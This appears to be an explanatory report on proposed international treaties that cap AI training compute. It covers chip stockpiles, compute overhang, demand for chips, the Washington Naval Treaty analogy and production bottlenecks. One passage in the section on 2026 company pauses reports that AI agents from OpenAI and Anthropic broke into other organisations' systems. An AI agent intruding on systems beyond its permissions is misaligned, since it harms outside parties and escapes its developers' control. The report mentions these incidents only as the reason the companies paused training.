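# AI chip stockpiles under agreements that limit training compute

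## What compute agreements limit and what they leave free to grow

A compute agreement is a proposed international treaty that would slow or stop the development of more powerful AI by restricting the computing power used for it. No group of states has tried one, so claims about how one would work rest almost entirely on draft texts, models and comparisons with other treaties. Most drafts that set a numerical limit cap the amount of computation anyone may use to train an AI model. That rule alone does not stop companies or governments from buying chips. They can therefore stockpile chips while the rule holds and, if it breaks down, train with far more of them than it allowed.

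### Compute, chips and how to count them

Compute is the computing power that goes into training or running an AI model. Its basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP from start to finish, while the speed of a chip is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses "FLOPS" for the rate and "FLOP" for the total. The one-letter difference is easy to miss, but a treaty that caps the total is very different from one that caps the rate.

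In training, chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. Largely the same chips can do both, which matters for treaties because a data centre built for inference can usually switch to training.

Chips differ in speed, so researchers count them in H100-equivalents, named after a chip Nvidia released in 2022. A chip twice as fast as the H100 counts as two. One H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40% of that.

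The chip stock is all the working AI chips in existence at a given time, and the production flow is what factories add to it each year. If the flow is halved, the stock keeps growing, but more slowly, until old chips fail faster than new ones arrive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Feith (2026) gave the US Senate's banking committee an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that US production in 2026 comes to roughly 6.89 million B300-equivalents. The B300 is newer and considerably faster than Nvidia's H100, so the figure would be larger in H100-equivalents. Even if each B300-equivalent is counted as one chip, that year's production is about a third of the counted stock. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (CNAS, 2026) reports that chip production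 had become a binding constraint on how fast companies could add compute.

### Four things a treaty can cap

Compute agreements most often limit the size of training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. The limit is low enough to forbid new training runs as large as those for two 2025 models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which by the paper's figures took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

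A treaty can also cap the speed of a cluster, a group of chips that work together on one job. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) sets the cap at 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, sets it at 10^19. A speed cap slows down a forbidden run. At 10^19 FLOP per second, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes more than three years, even if every chip runs at full speed. But the owner of one legal cluster may build more of them unless another rule forbids it.

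A hardware limit caps the number of chips that anyone may make or hold, and it is the only one of the four limits that acts directly on the stock. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals and found a cap on chip production in only two, the MIRI draft and the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues. Six of the eight would track new chips as they leave the factory, which would let the parties see how fast the stock is growing but would not slow it.

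The last target is how chips are used. Inspectors, or devices on the chips themselves, check that a data centre is running existing models and not training a new one. The MIRI draft relies heavily on such checks. Anyone with a group of chips faster than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. This requirement does not limit the total number of chips.

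Leaving the chip stock alone has a coherent rationale. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that wherever there is enough capacity to violate an agreement, that capacity must be under a control regime. A stock of any size meets this condition as long as inspectors can see all of it and can cut the power. Plan A, a prominent recent example of an agreement that rests on verification, comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence until 2040, ten years after it would otherwise have arrived. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the plan, say states could check such a deal because about 99% of the relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare to each other.

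The principle does not cover what happens if the control regime fails. Koopmanschap and Barten say that their analysis stops at the detection of a violation and leaves the response to others. If the regime does fail, the size of the chip stockpile matters a great deal, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose a country owns 1 million H100-equivalents when a treaty caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP. It complies for three years while buying another million chips each year, all for data centres that serve existing models, and inspectors correctly find no violation. At the start, the country could have finished a forbidden run of 10^27 FLOP in about 29 days, using every chip at 40% of rated speed (10^27 FLOP, divided by 4 × 10^20 FLOP per second, is 2.5 million seconds). Three years later, with 4 million chips, the same run would take about a week. No real cluster of that size would run so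 smoothly, but the example shows how a country could cut the time it needs for a forbidden run to a quarter while complying with the treaty throughout.

### Where the proposals draw the line

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Four specify a threshold, and the other four cover ways to verify an agreement without specifying a threshold.

| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Licence or monitoring for runs above | Cap on the speed of one cluster | Cap on chip production |
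|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | None, but monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents | Yes |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None | Yes |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | No |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | No |

The 10^25 entry is less strict than it looks. Al Ramiah and colleagues give the figure as an example of an initial ceiling, often cited in regulatory proposals, that would trigger closer scrutiny. Under their own plan, an expert panel would revise the number over time. Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, nonetheless lists 10^25 among the strict limits.

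The highest ban threshold is a thousand times the lowest, so "a limit on training compute" can mean anything from outlawing models like those of 2025 to allowing much larger ones. Better algorithms and data also get more capability out of the same compute, so a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would permit stronger models in 2030 than in 2025. The MIRI draft restricts certain kinds of AI research for this reason, and Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to change the threshold quickly.

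The two proposals with the tightest limits on training also cap production, while the two with the loosest limits rely on speed caps and licences. But the last column of the table does not follow from the others, and the FLOP figures alone do not show which of these treaties would let the stock grow.

### The worry about overhang

Compute overhang is the gap between the compute that developers may use for training and the compute they could use immediately if allowed. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude. For example, a developer who may train with 10^24 FLOP but has enough chips for a quick run of 10^27 FLOP has an overhang of three orders of magnitude.

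The philosopher Nick Bostrom earlier used the term "hardware overhang" in a slightly different sense. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), it meant powerful hardware that exists before the software that could exploit it. If somebody writes a program as capable as a human being when computers are already cheap and plentiful, it can run in vast numbers of copies, or at great speed, almost immediately. A commenter on the AI Impacts post guessed that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips for training and needs about 8 to run, which would mean the cluster that trained it could run more than a thousand copies.

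OpenAI later used the idea to argue for moving early. In February 2023, in a post about its plans for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work), it wrote that shorter timelines would probably bring a slower takeoff because there would be less compute overhang. The next month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Some critics objected that the pause would create an overhang. They said chips would keep getting better and more numerous during the pause, so when it ended the laboratories would jump to roughly where they would have been anyway, and everyone else would have less time to adjust.

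In Bostrom's version of a hardware overhang, there are enough chips to run an advanced AI system, but nobody has written the program yet. The 2023 version describes developers who have the chips for a training run but aren't permitted to do it. A treaty that caps training could produce both situations at once, because data centres could fill with chips that nobody may train on but that could run a great many copies of the next system developed.

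AI Impacts accepts the worry in part. On its account, a limit on training leads to rapid progress later only if two things are both true: the limit ends suddenly, or somebody evades it, and progress can then largely catch up with where it would have been. Sudden endings are easy to imagine. The rule might reach an expiry date that nobody renews, a court might strike it down, or a government might take fright at a rival's advance and repeal it. About catching up, the post is frank that the answer lies somewhere between full recovery and none, and that its author doesn't know where. It offers reasons and no data, and doubts that history contains a good analogue. (How large a jump to expect is a question about the speed of AI progress once the limit has gone.)

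The post calls it "far too strong" to say that slowing AI generally creates an overhang, since some ways of slowing it, such as making compute more expensive, clearly do not. It describes a cap on training compute as the most central example of a policy that might. This fits the example above, where the trouble came from the chips the obedient country kept buying. A cap on chip production would have removed most of that trouble.

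### What exists in December 2026

News reports up to early December 2026 describe no agreement between the United States and China that limits training compute or chips. But after a summit in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' wording, which differs mainly in that Washington now calls the technology "super intelligence".

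The November talks did not go much further, at least in public. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent afterwards announced an understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that even this understanding appears in no written statement from the talks.

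The other candidate is a domestic agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers: technical controls inside each company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. None of these layers caps training runs or chip purchases, so a company could comply fully and still double its chip stock each year.

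Washington unilaterally imposed the existing chip rules between the two countries. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The H200, which requires a licence, is still the best Nvidia chip that China may buy, and Bessent told CNBC that China has placed few orders for it. These export rules affect who can use the chips but do not cap the world's stock, and American companies can still buy the chips denied to Chinese ones. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects tariffs to be the unresolved issue.

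## Whether a limit on training slows the buying of chips

Companies buy AI chips because they expect to earn money with them, so a rule that forbids one of the main uses of a chip should lead some of them to buy fewer. If enough of them do, the stockpile at the end of a pause will be much smaller than it would be if hardware kept improving and accumulating while the training limit held, as people who worry about overhang assume.

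### The case that companies would buy fewer chips

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* (2024), an essay drafted in August 2023, argues that a pause would reduce investment in nearly everything AI developers need. This includes hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, such as tools for very large training jobs or a concentration of very good people working on one problem. Companies pay for all of this because they expect it to lead to better models. If those models are illegal, chip designers spend less on the next generation, manufacturers delay expanding their factories, and fewer people enter the field. Once the pause ends, the industry has to make up these shortfalls, and some of the steps can only be done in sequence.

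The author grants that a sharp jump would be less surprising after a pause that suppressed only one input while everything else carried on at full speed. The argument therefore depends on how widely the loss of demand spreads.

A limit on training most obviously reduces demand for chips by ruling out the training runs that would have used them. It also reduces demand more slowly, through revenue. AI Impacts describes a loop in which better models bring in money and attract investment, which pays for more compute and draws in more researchers. A cap weakens this loop because a company loses the revenue from any better model it can't release.

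Investors may lose confidence well before revenue falls, because much of today's buying depends on growth that hasn't happened yet. Anthropic is a good example. On 26 October 2026 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure a US company makes before selling shares to the public. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* reports that its contracts for computing power and other infrastructure could total $807 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five largest would cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $46 billion at an annual rate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup the spending.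 If a treaty froze its models at their current level, investors would have good reason to doubt that it will ever earn that much.

On the other hand, a freeze would relieve Anthropic of its largest cost, research and training, which is the main source of its operating loss. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying to run its models for customers. A company barred from training could therefore be quite profitable for a while.

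The profit might not last, because rivals would catch up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months. If all developers stopped at the same training limit, those behind could reach it and compete on price. Cheaper AI would then attract more users, and serving them would take more chips, but the leading developers would have less money to buy them. Chip purchases could therefore rise or fall.

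### How much demand a limit would remove directly

The direct loss of demand is easier to estimate, because developers have started to reveal what they use their compute for.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which had taken a larger share the year before. Anthropic devotes a larger share to R&D than OpenAI does. It spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. By Tom's Hardware's calculation, at most 27% of that went on serving customers, at most another 7% on free access to its chatbot, and at least 66% on training, research and the company's own use of its models. A year earlier, serving customers had taken at most 44%.

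Developers use most of their R&D compute for work other than training the models they release. Before the final training run, a developer tests ideas at smaller scales, generates artificial training data and trains models it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of final runs with total R&D compute spending at three companies. Final runs accounted for 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion, and for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. Their share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because final runs keep chips busier than experiments do.

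Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Chips take time to install, so perhaps only 16 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents were running by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| What the limit stops at the five developers | H100-equivalents freed | Share of the 16 million running |
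|---|---|---|
| Final training runs only | 0.3 to 0.7 million | 2 to 4% |
| All R&D, if each developer divides its compute as OpenAI did in 2025 | 3.1 million | 19% |
| All R&D and internal use, if each divides it as Anthropic did in 2026 | 4.0 million | 25% |

The table applies one or two companies' habits to all five, and it leaves out every other developer, including the Chinese ones. The number of running chips is also uncertain. Epoch AI says it may have been closer to 12 million, which would raise every percentage by a third. But these errors are too small to close the gap between the top row and the others. A treaty that stopped only the final training runs would leave nearly all the world's AI chips doing what they do now.

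Purchases would fall by a larger percentage than use, at least at first, because developers could reuse freed chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, which means buyers added about 13 million H100-equivalents. Suppose R&D at the five developers had ended that year and nobody had found another use for the chips. The 3.1 million freed chips would have replaced about 23% of the year's purchases. Buyers would also not have needed the new chips that would have gone to R&D, about another 19%. So purchases would have dropped by roughly two-fifths in the first year and a fifth in each later one. If the treaty stopped only final runs, the first-year drop would be 4 to 10% by the same arithmetic.

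R&D could also continue under a low limit. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, would take one H100 about 79 years at 40% of its rated speed, or 1,000 H100s about a month. OpenAI used around 900,000 H100-equivalents for R&D in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI could keep all of them busy with more than 11,000 runs a year, each just under the limit. A FLOP limit alone would permit this, though a company that could never scale up the results would be unlikely to want that many experiments, and the MIRI draft also restricts research directly.

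### Who would take the chips instead

The two-fifths figure depends on nobody else wanting the chips, which looks like a poor assumption in 2026. In its filing, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, Anthropic describes a business in which "customer demand exceeds available compute". Epoch AI reports that GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of the year, and that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

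With a queue like this, a fall in demand may not reduce purchases at all. If buyers want 130 chips at the current price and factories can make only 100, a training limit that removes demand for 20 leaves buyers wanting 110, and the factories still sell everything they make. Prices fall somewhat and the queue gets shorter. The limit slows accumulation only if it removes demand for more than 30. Nobody knows how long the real queue is, and it would shrink if investors lost confidence.

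Anthropic can also move chips between jobs, because all its workloads share one pool of compute. If it moved all its R&D compute to serving customers, it would have about three times as much capacity for them as in the first half of 2026. Its spending on serving paying customers grew 2.3-fold over the preceding year. At that rate, customers would take about 15 months to use up the extra capacity, and Anthropic would not need to buy chips for them until then. A chip shortage held that growth back, so the capacity could run out sooner. But better models also drove the growth, and a treaty would stop those, so it could last much longer. Anthropic's revenue growth had already slowed by the third quarter, and Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for its products is nearing saturation.

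Readers of *Against “argument from overhang risk”* made several of these objections when it appeared. One pointed out that gamers paid for Nvidia's chips long before AI laboratories did, and that demand for running existing models would keep rising during a pause. Another expected existing commitments to keep hardware research going for a few years. A third argued that the only realistic pause is one on the largest training runs, which would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place. (The 90% is a guess, and the commenter didn't derive it.)

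They also disagreed about the cause of the 2023 chip shortage. The author attributed it to cautious manufacturers, who would become more cautious if their largest customers stopped growing. A commenter replied that there are physical limits on how fast anyone can build, and that a near-monopolist such as Nvidia holds back output to keep prices up. The reply seems stronger in the short run, because a manufacturer that can't meet its orders has no reason to slow down when it loses a few. Over five or ten years the author's view is more plausible, because someone must decide to pay for each new factory.

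The same commenter estimated that a three-year pause would make the next training run about 32,000 times larger, counting better algorithms as extra compute. The estimate multiplies factors of 64 for chips, 64 for algorithms and 8 for higher spending. But the factor for chips assumes three new generations in three years, each four times better than the last, and so assumes that Nvidia's plans don't depend on its customers. The essay denies that, so the estimate can't count as evidence against it.

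### Buying for the day the limit ends

Some companies might keep buying chips because they expect to train again, but this would be an expensive way to prepare. Epoch AI notes that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, a company that needs compute in three years can get it for less than half the price by waiting (1 ÷ 1.3³ is about 0.46). A company that expects a long pause does better to reserve factory capacity, land and electricity. Stockpiling chips makes commercial sense only if the pause will end soon or if chip sales will be banned later.

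A government may want a reserve of chips in case a rival breaks the agreement. For that purpose, a chip already in the country is worth far more than a cheaper one in three years. Each side's reserve gives the other a reason to enlarge its own, so state purchases could grow during a pause even while private purchases fell.

Chips ordered before the treaty would keep arriving. Anthropic told investors that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. One of its contracts, with Amazon, is worth $110 billion and runs until 2036. Muppidi and Hirsch note that Anthropic must pay for any compute it cannot cancel, even if it doesn't use it. Some contracts are easier to leave. In a filing quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX describes a deal with Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which either side can end with 90 days' notice.

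If a developer cancels its lease on chips, the chips stay where they are. Their owner looks for another tenant and probably accepts a lower rent. The lost income makes the owner less likely to order more chips, so cancellations slow the growth of the stock but don't shrink it.

### What Chinese buyers did before export controls

US export controls provide some evidence of how buyers behave when they expect a limit. The controls of October 2022 barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China, so the company made a slower version, the A800. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $1 billion of A800s for delivery that year. They had also ordered $4 billion of chips for 2024, partly out of fear that Washington would tighten the rules. In October 2023, Washington extended the ban to more chips, including the A800.

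Buyers did the same with chip parts and chipmaking machines. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and several Chinese start-ups were stockpiling high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, from Samsung. China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of that year. US restrictions on the memory followed in December. China's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to about $50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI.

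Huawei also accumulated unfinished chips. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for Huawei's Ascend 910B. A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. Government sources told Allen that Huawei had obtained all of them. An inspector who counted only finished chips would have missed these dies.

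Sales dropped abruptly once controls took effect. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of the H20, another chip designed for China, in the quarter that ended in April 2025. Then the US government required a licence for it, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments.

This episode is a weak guide to the effects of a training limit. Chinese companies expected to lose access to chips while keeping the right to train with them, so they had good reason to buy early. A training limit leaves chips on sale and removes one reason to want them. AI companies everywhere were also increasing their orders in those years, so nobody can tell from the totals how much of the Chinese buying was stockpiling. The episode is more relevant to a treaty that limits hardware. If negotiators spent a year on such a treaty in public, buyers could use that time to order chips ahead of it.

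### Spending during the company pauses of 2026

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Axios reported in August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that OpenAI had suspended part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused training again, this time for its most capable models.

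Chip suppliers apparently did not expect to lose business. On 26 August, while OpenAI's largest run was still on hold, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion and forecast $108 billion for the next quarter, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*.

Anthropic also still seems to want more compute. Its October filing listed failing to secure enough computing power among its major risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. He also reads the filing as a statement that Anthropic will not slow its progress unless the rest of the industry does.

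These pauses are weak evidence of how a treaty would affect chip orders. They covered only part of two companies' training, and both companies intended to resume, so they had no reason to revise ten-year contracts over a few idle weeks. A brief dip in orders would not show up in quarterly accounts, and the $800 billion includes contracts that Anthropic signed before its pause. The episode does show that a developer can stop some training without its suppliers lowering their forecasts. One would expect roughly the same under a treaty that everybody thought would collapse within months.

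### The Washington Naval Treaty

Warship limits provide a longer historical test. On 6 February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to stop a race in building capital ships, which meant battleships and battlecruisers. The treaty limited each party's capital ships to an eventual total of 525,000 tons for the United States and for Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It also limited any new capital ship to 35,000 tons and, with a few exceptions, barred the parties from starting one for about ten years. They had to scrap many of the ships they already owned or were building. Aircraft carriers had separate totals, including 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain.

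The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers. No navy had a 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns in 1922, but navies quickly treated this maximum as the standard design. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 finally capped the number of these heavy cruisers, at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. By then Japan had already built or begun all 12 of its ships. The United States also converted two battlecruisers it could no longer finish as planned into the carriers Lexington and Saratoga, which the Washington treaty expressly permitted.

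Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired on 31 December 1936. Britain laid down two battleships, King George V and Prince of Wales, the next day. The United States began North Carolina in October 1937, and about a week later Japan began Yamato, a ship of more than 60,000 tons. In July 1940 the US Congress authorised about 1.3 million tons of new warships in a single act. By then Japan was at war in China and Germany had overrun France, so the treaty's expiry explains only part of the surge.

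British shipyards could not quickly make up for a fifteen-year gap in battleship orders. The battleship King George V entered service in December 1940, almost four years after work on it began. Britain's capacity to make armour had shrunk so much during the gap that the navy bought some of its armour plate from Czechoslovakia. This supports the main claim of *Against “argument from overhang risk”* that when customers stop ordering for long enough, suppliers lose the capacity to produce and take years to rebuild it.

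But the treaty achieved this by limiting the ships themselves. A rule that caps training but not chips is more like a treaty that bans firing a battleship's guns but lets shipyards keep building battleships. The move to cruisers was also less dangerous than a move from training to inference would be, because a navy could not quickly turn a 10,000-ton cruiser into a battleship, whereas the owner of an inference data centre can usually switch it to training.

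### When a training limit would slow accumulation

The effect on chip buying probably depends most on how long buyers expect the limit to last. For the first year or so, deliveries depend mainly on orders placed before the treaty. After that, a limit that everyone expected to last ten years could discourage new factories and chip designs, much as the naval treaty weakened Britain's armour industry. A limit that everyone expected to fail within two years would discourage very little and would give governments a reason to stockpile. The treaty most likely to collapse would therefore also leave behind the most chips.

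If the treaty leaves inference unrestricted, other users could take over the chips no longer needed for training. With demand as strong as it was in 2026, this might take a year or two, and chip purchases would grow more slowly for a time before recovering. If the treaty also restricted inference, or stopped R&D as well as final training runs, demand would fall by more than waiting buyers could make up. The drop would be even larger if a few developers came to use most of the world's chips, as Epoch AI thinks they may within several years.

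A limit on hardware would not depend on any of these guesses about demand. But it would have to count chips from a date before the negotiations became public, or buyers could place their orders first. Without a hardware limit, a training limit would probably do no more than slow the growth of the stock.

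## How the chip stock grows and wears out during a pause

The number of chips at the end of a pause depends on how many the factories make and how many old ones stop working. Nearly all of today's AI chips are new, so the stock would keep growing quickly for several years even if yearly production never rose again.

### The stock equation

Next year's stock equals this year's stock, minus the chips that fail or that their owners retire, plus the new chips weighted by their speed. In symbols:

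S(next year) = (1 − w) × S(this year) + N × v

S is the stock in H100-equivalents, w is the share of it that drops out during the year, N is the number of new chips, and v is their average speed as a multiple of the H100's.

N and v can change separately. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. N was about 65% higher than in the previous quarter, but the chips' combined computing power doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because a larger share of them were a faster type. As a result, v rose by about 21%, to 2.5.

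Over longer periods, the number of chips and the performance of each chip have contributed about equally to growth in computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that both grew 1.6-fold a year in the leading systems, so total performance grew about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months.

The gains in speed may become harder to sustain. Some came from doing arithmetic with less precise numbers, since halving the precision roughly doubles how many operations a chip can perform. AI chips have gone from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and even 4-bit ones, and there is little or no room to go lower, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

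### The size of the stock in 2026

Epoch AI estimated the total of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 from company accounts and press reports. The number of physical chips is also about 20 million, because older chips slower than an H100 offset newer ones that are more than twice as fast. For most chip types, the true number could be higher or lower by a factor of about 1.5, according to *AI Chip Sales*. The total doesn't subtract chips that have broken down.

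Epoch AI reports that the computing power chip designers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed again in 2026, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull between two generations of chips, as Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

If additions grow 2.5-fold in 2026 as well, they will rise from 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025 to about 33 million, bringing the stock to about 53 million by the end of the year. This matches the 2.6-fold growth in compute capacity over a year that Epoch AI reported in November. But the Institute for Progress estimates US production in 2026 at 6.89 million B300-equivalents, or only about 17 million H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's conversion rate. If the whole world added no more than that, the stock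 would reach about 37 million. Epoch AI's more recent figures support the higher number, but a treaty negotiator in December 2026 would have to work with a range of perhaps 37 to 53 million.

The stock is also very young. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for each type of chip add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 6.9 million at the end of 2024. Chips sold in 2025 made up about two thirds of the total at the end of that year, and chips sold before 2024 made up about 8%. If all of those older chips had failed at the end of 2025, the world would have lost less computing power than it added in an average two months of that year.

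### How long chips last

Epoch AI thinks Nvidia's AI chips typically last three to six years. If chips drop out of use at a steady rate, the stock shrinks by 17% to 33% of its initial size each year, not counting new chips. The exact lifetime is disputed, partly because very few of these chips are old enough to show it.

How fast chips wear out barely affects the total stock at present. If 20% of the stock had gone out of use during 2025, the loss would have been 1.4 million H100-equivalents, about a tenth of what factories added. Epoch AI calls the effect negligible and ignores it, which is reasonable while production grows this fast. Wear would matter a great deal under a treaty that froze or stopped production.

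Owners may also retire working chips when newer ones would earn more from the same electricity and floor space. For leading chip designs since 2017, the median time between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range from 2.3 to 4.5, according to Epoch AI. The chips remain widely used for other work after that.

A pause could lead owners to replace chips either later or earlier. If production stopped, owners would have nothing better to install, so they would probably run each chip until it failed, and chips might last longer than they do now. If production continued but electricity was scarce, owners would have good reason to replace chips early. The computation per watt of leading chips rises by about 40% each year, so a company that replaced its whole fleet with chips three years newer could get about 2.7 times (1.4³) the computing power from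 the same electricity supply.

### What holds production back

An AI chip needs a logic die, which does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply the die with data at the speed it needs. A process called advanced packaging joins them. The finished chip then needs electricity to run. A shortage of any of these can limit how fast the usable stock grows, and the tightest constraint has changed over time.

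Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. The leading method, TSMC's CoWoS, places the die and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, cites reports that TSMC expanded its CoWoS capacity 2.5-fold between 2023 and 2024 and planned to expand it 1.6-fold a year through 2026.

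Memory then became the tighter constraint. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it. In December 2025 a Micron executive said the gap between supply and demand was the largest he had seen in 25 years in the industry. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% to 63% between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%. The rise in memory's share fits the manufacturers' accounts of a shortage but doesn't prove one, since newer chips also carry more memory.

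Logic die production has more capacity that could shift to AI chips than packaging or memory does. The four largest chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced logic production, by Epoch AI's estimate. The rest of that logic production went into products such as smartphones. AI companies can outbid phone makers for it, at least for a few years. Even so, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes all three inputs as tight since 2023. Dean expects logic production to become the main limit after 2027 and to slow growth in chip output, measured by silicon area, from about 1.65-fold to 1.25-fold a year. New logic factories also need lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can make.

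Electricity limits how many chips can be used more than how many can be made. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated in January 2026 that the chips sold by then would alone draw more than 10 gigawatts. A data centre draws about twice as much as its chips, so running them all would take over 20 gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand. Builders have kept up fairly well so far. The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

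A power shortage reduces the risk from stockpiles less than a memory shortage does. A memory shortage prevents chips from being made, but chips that sit in a warehouse for lack of power can still be used later. A government preparing for a breakout could run them by cutting off electricity to other users.

Memory is the most likely bottleneck in AI chip production in 2026. It was the tightest constraint at the end of 2025, when Epoch AI's component figures stop, and new memory plants take years to build. Whatever the bottleneck is, it keeps production from jumping suddenly during a pause but doesn't reduce output from existing lines. A memory plant that opens during the pause will keep supplying chips as long as somebody buys them.

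### Growth, freeze and stop compared

Suppose a pause begins with a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, roughly what the world may have at the end of 2026, and that the stock has been tripling each year. A year earlier it was about 17 million, so the other 33 million, two thirds of the total, are less than a year old.

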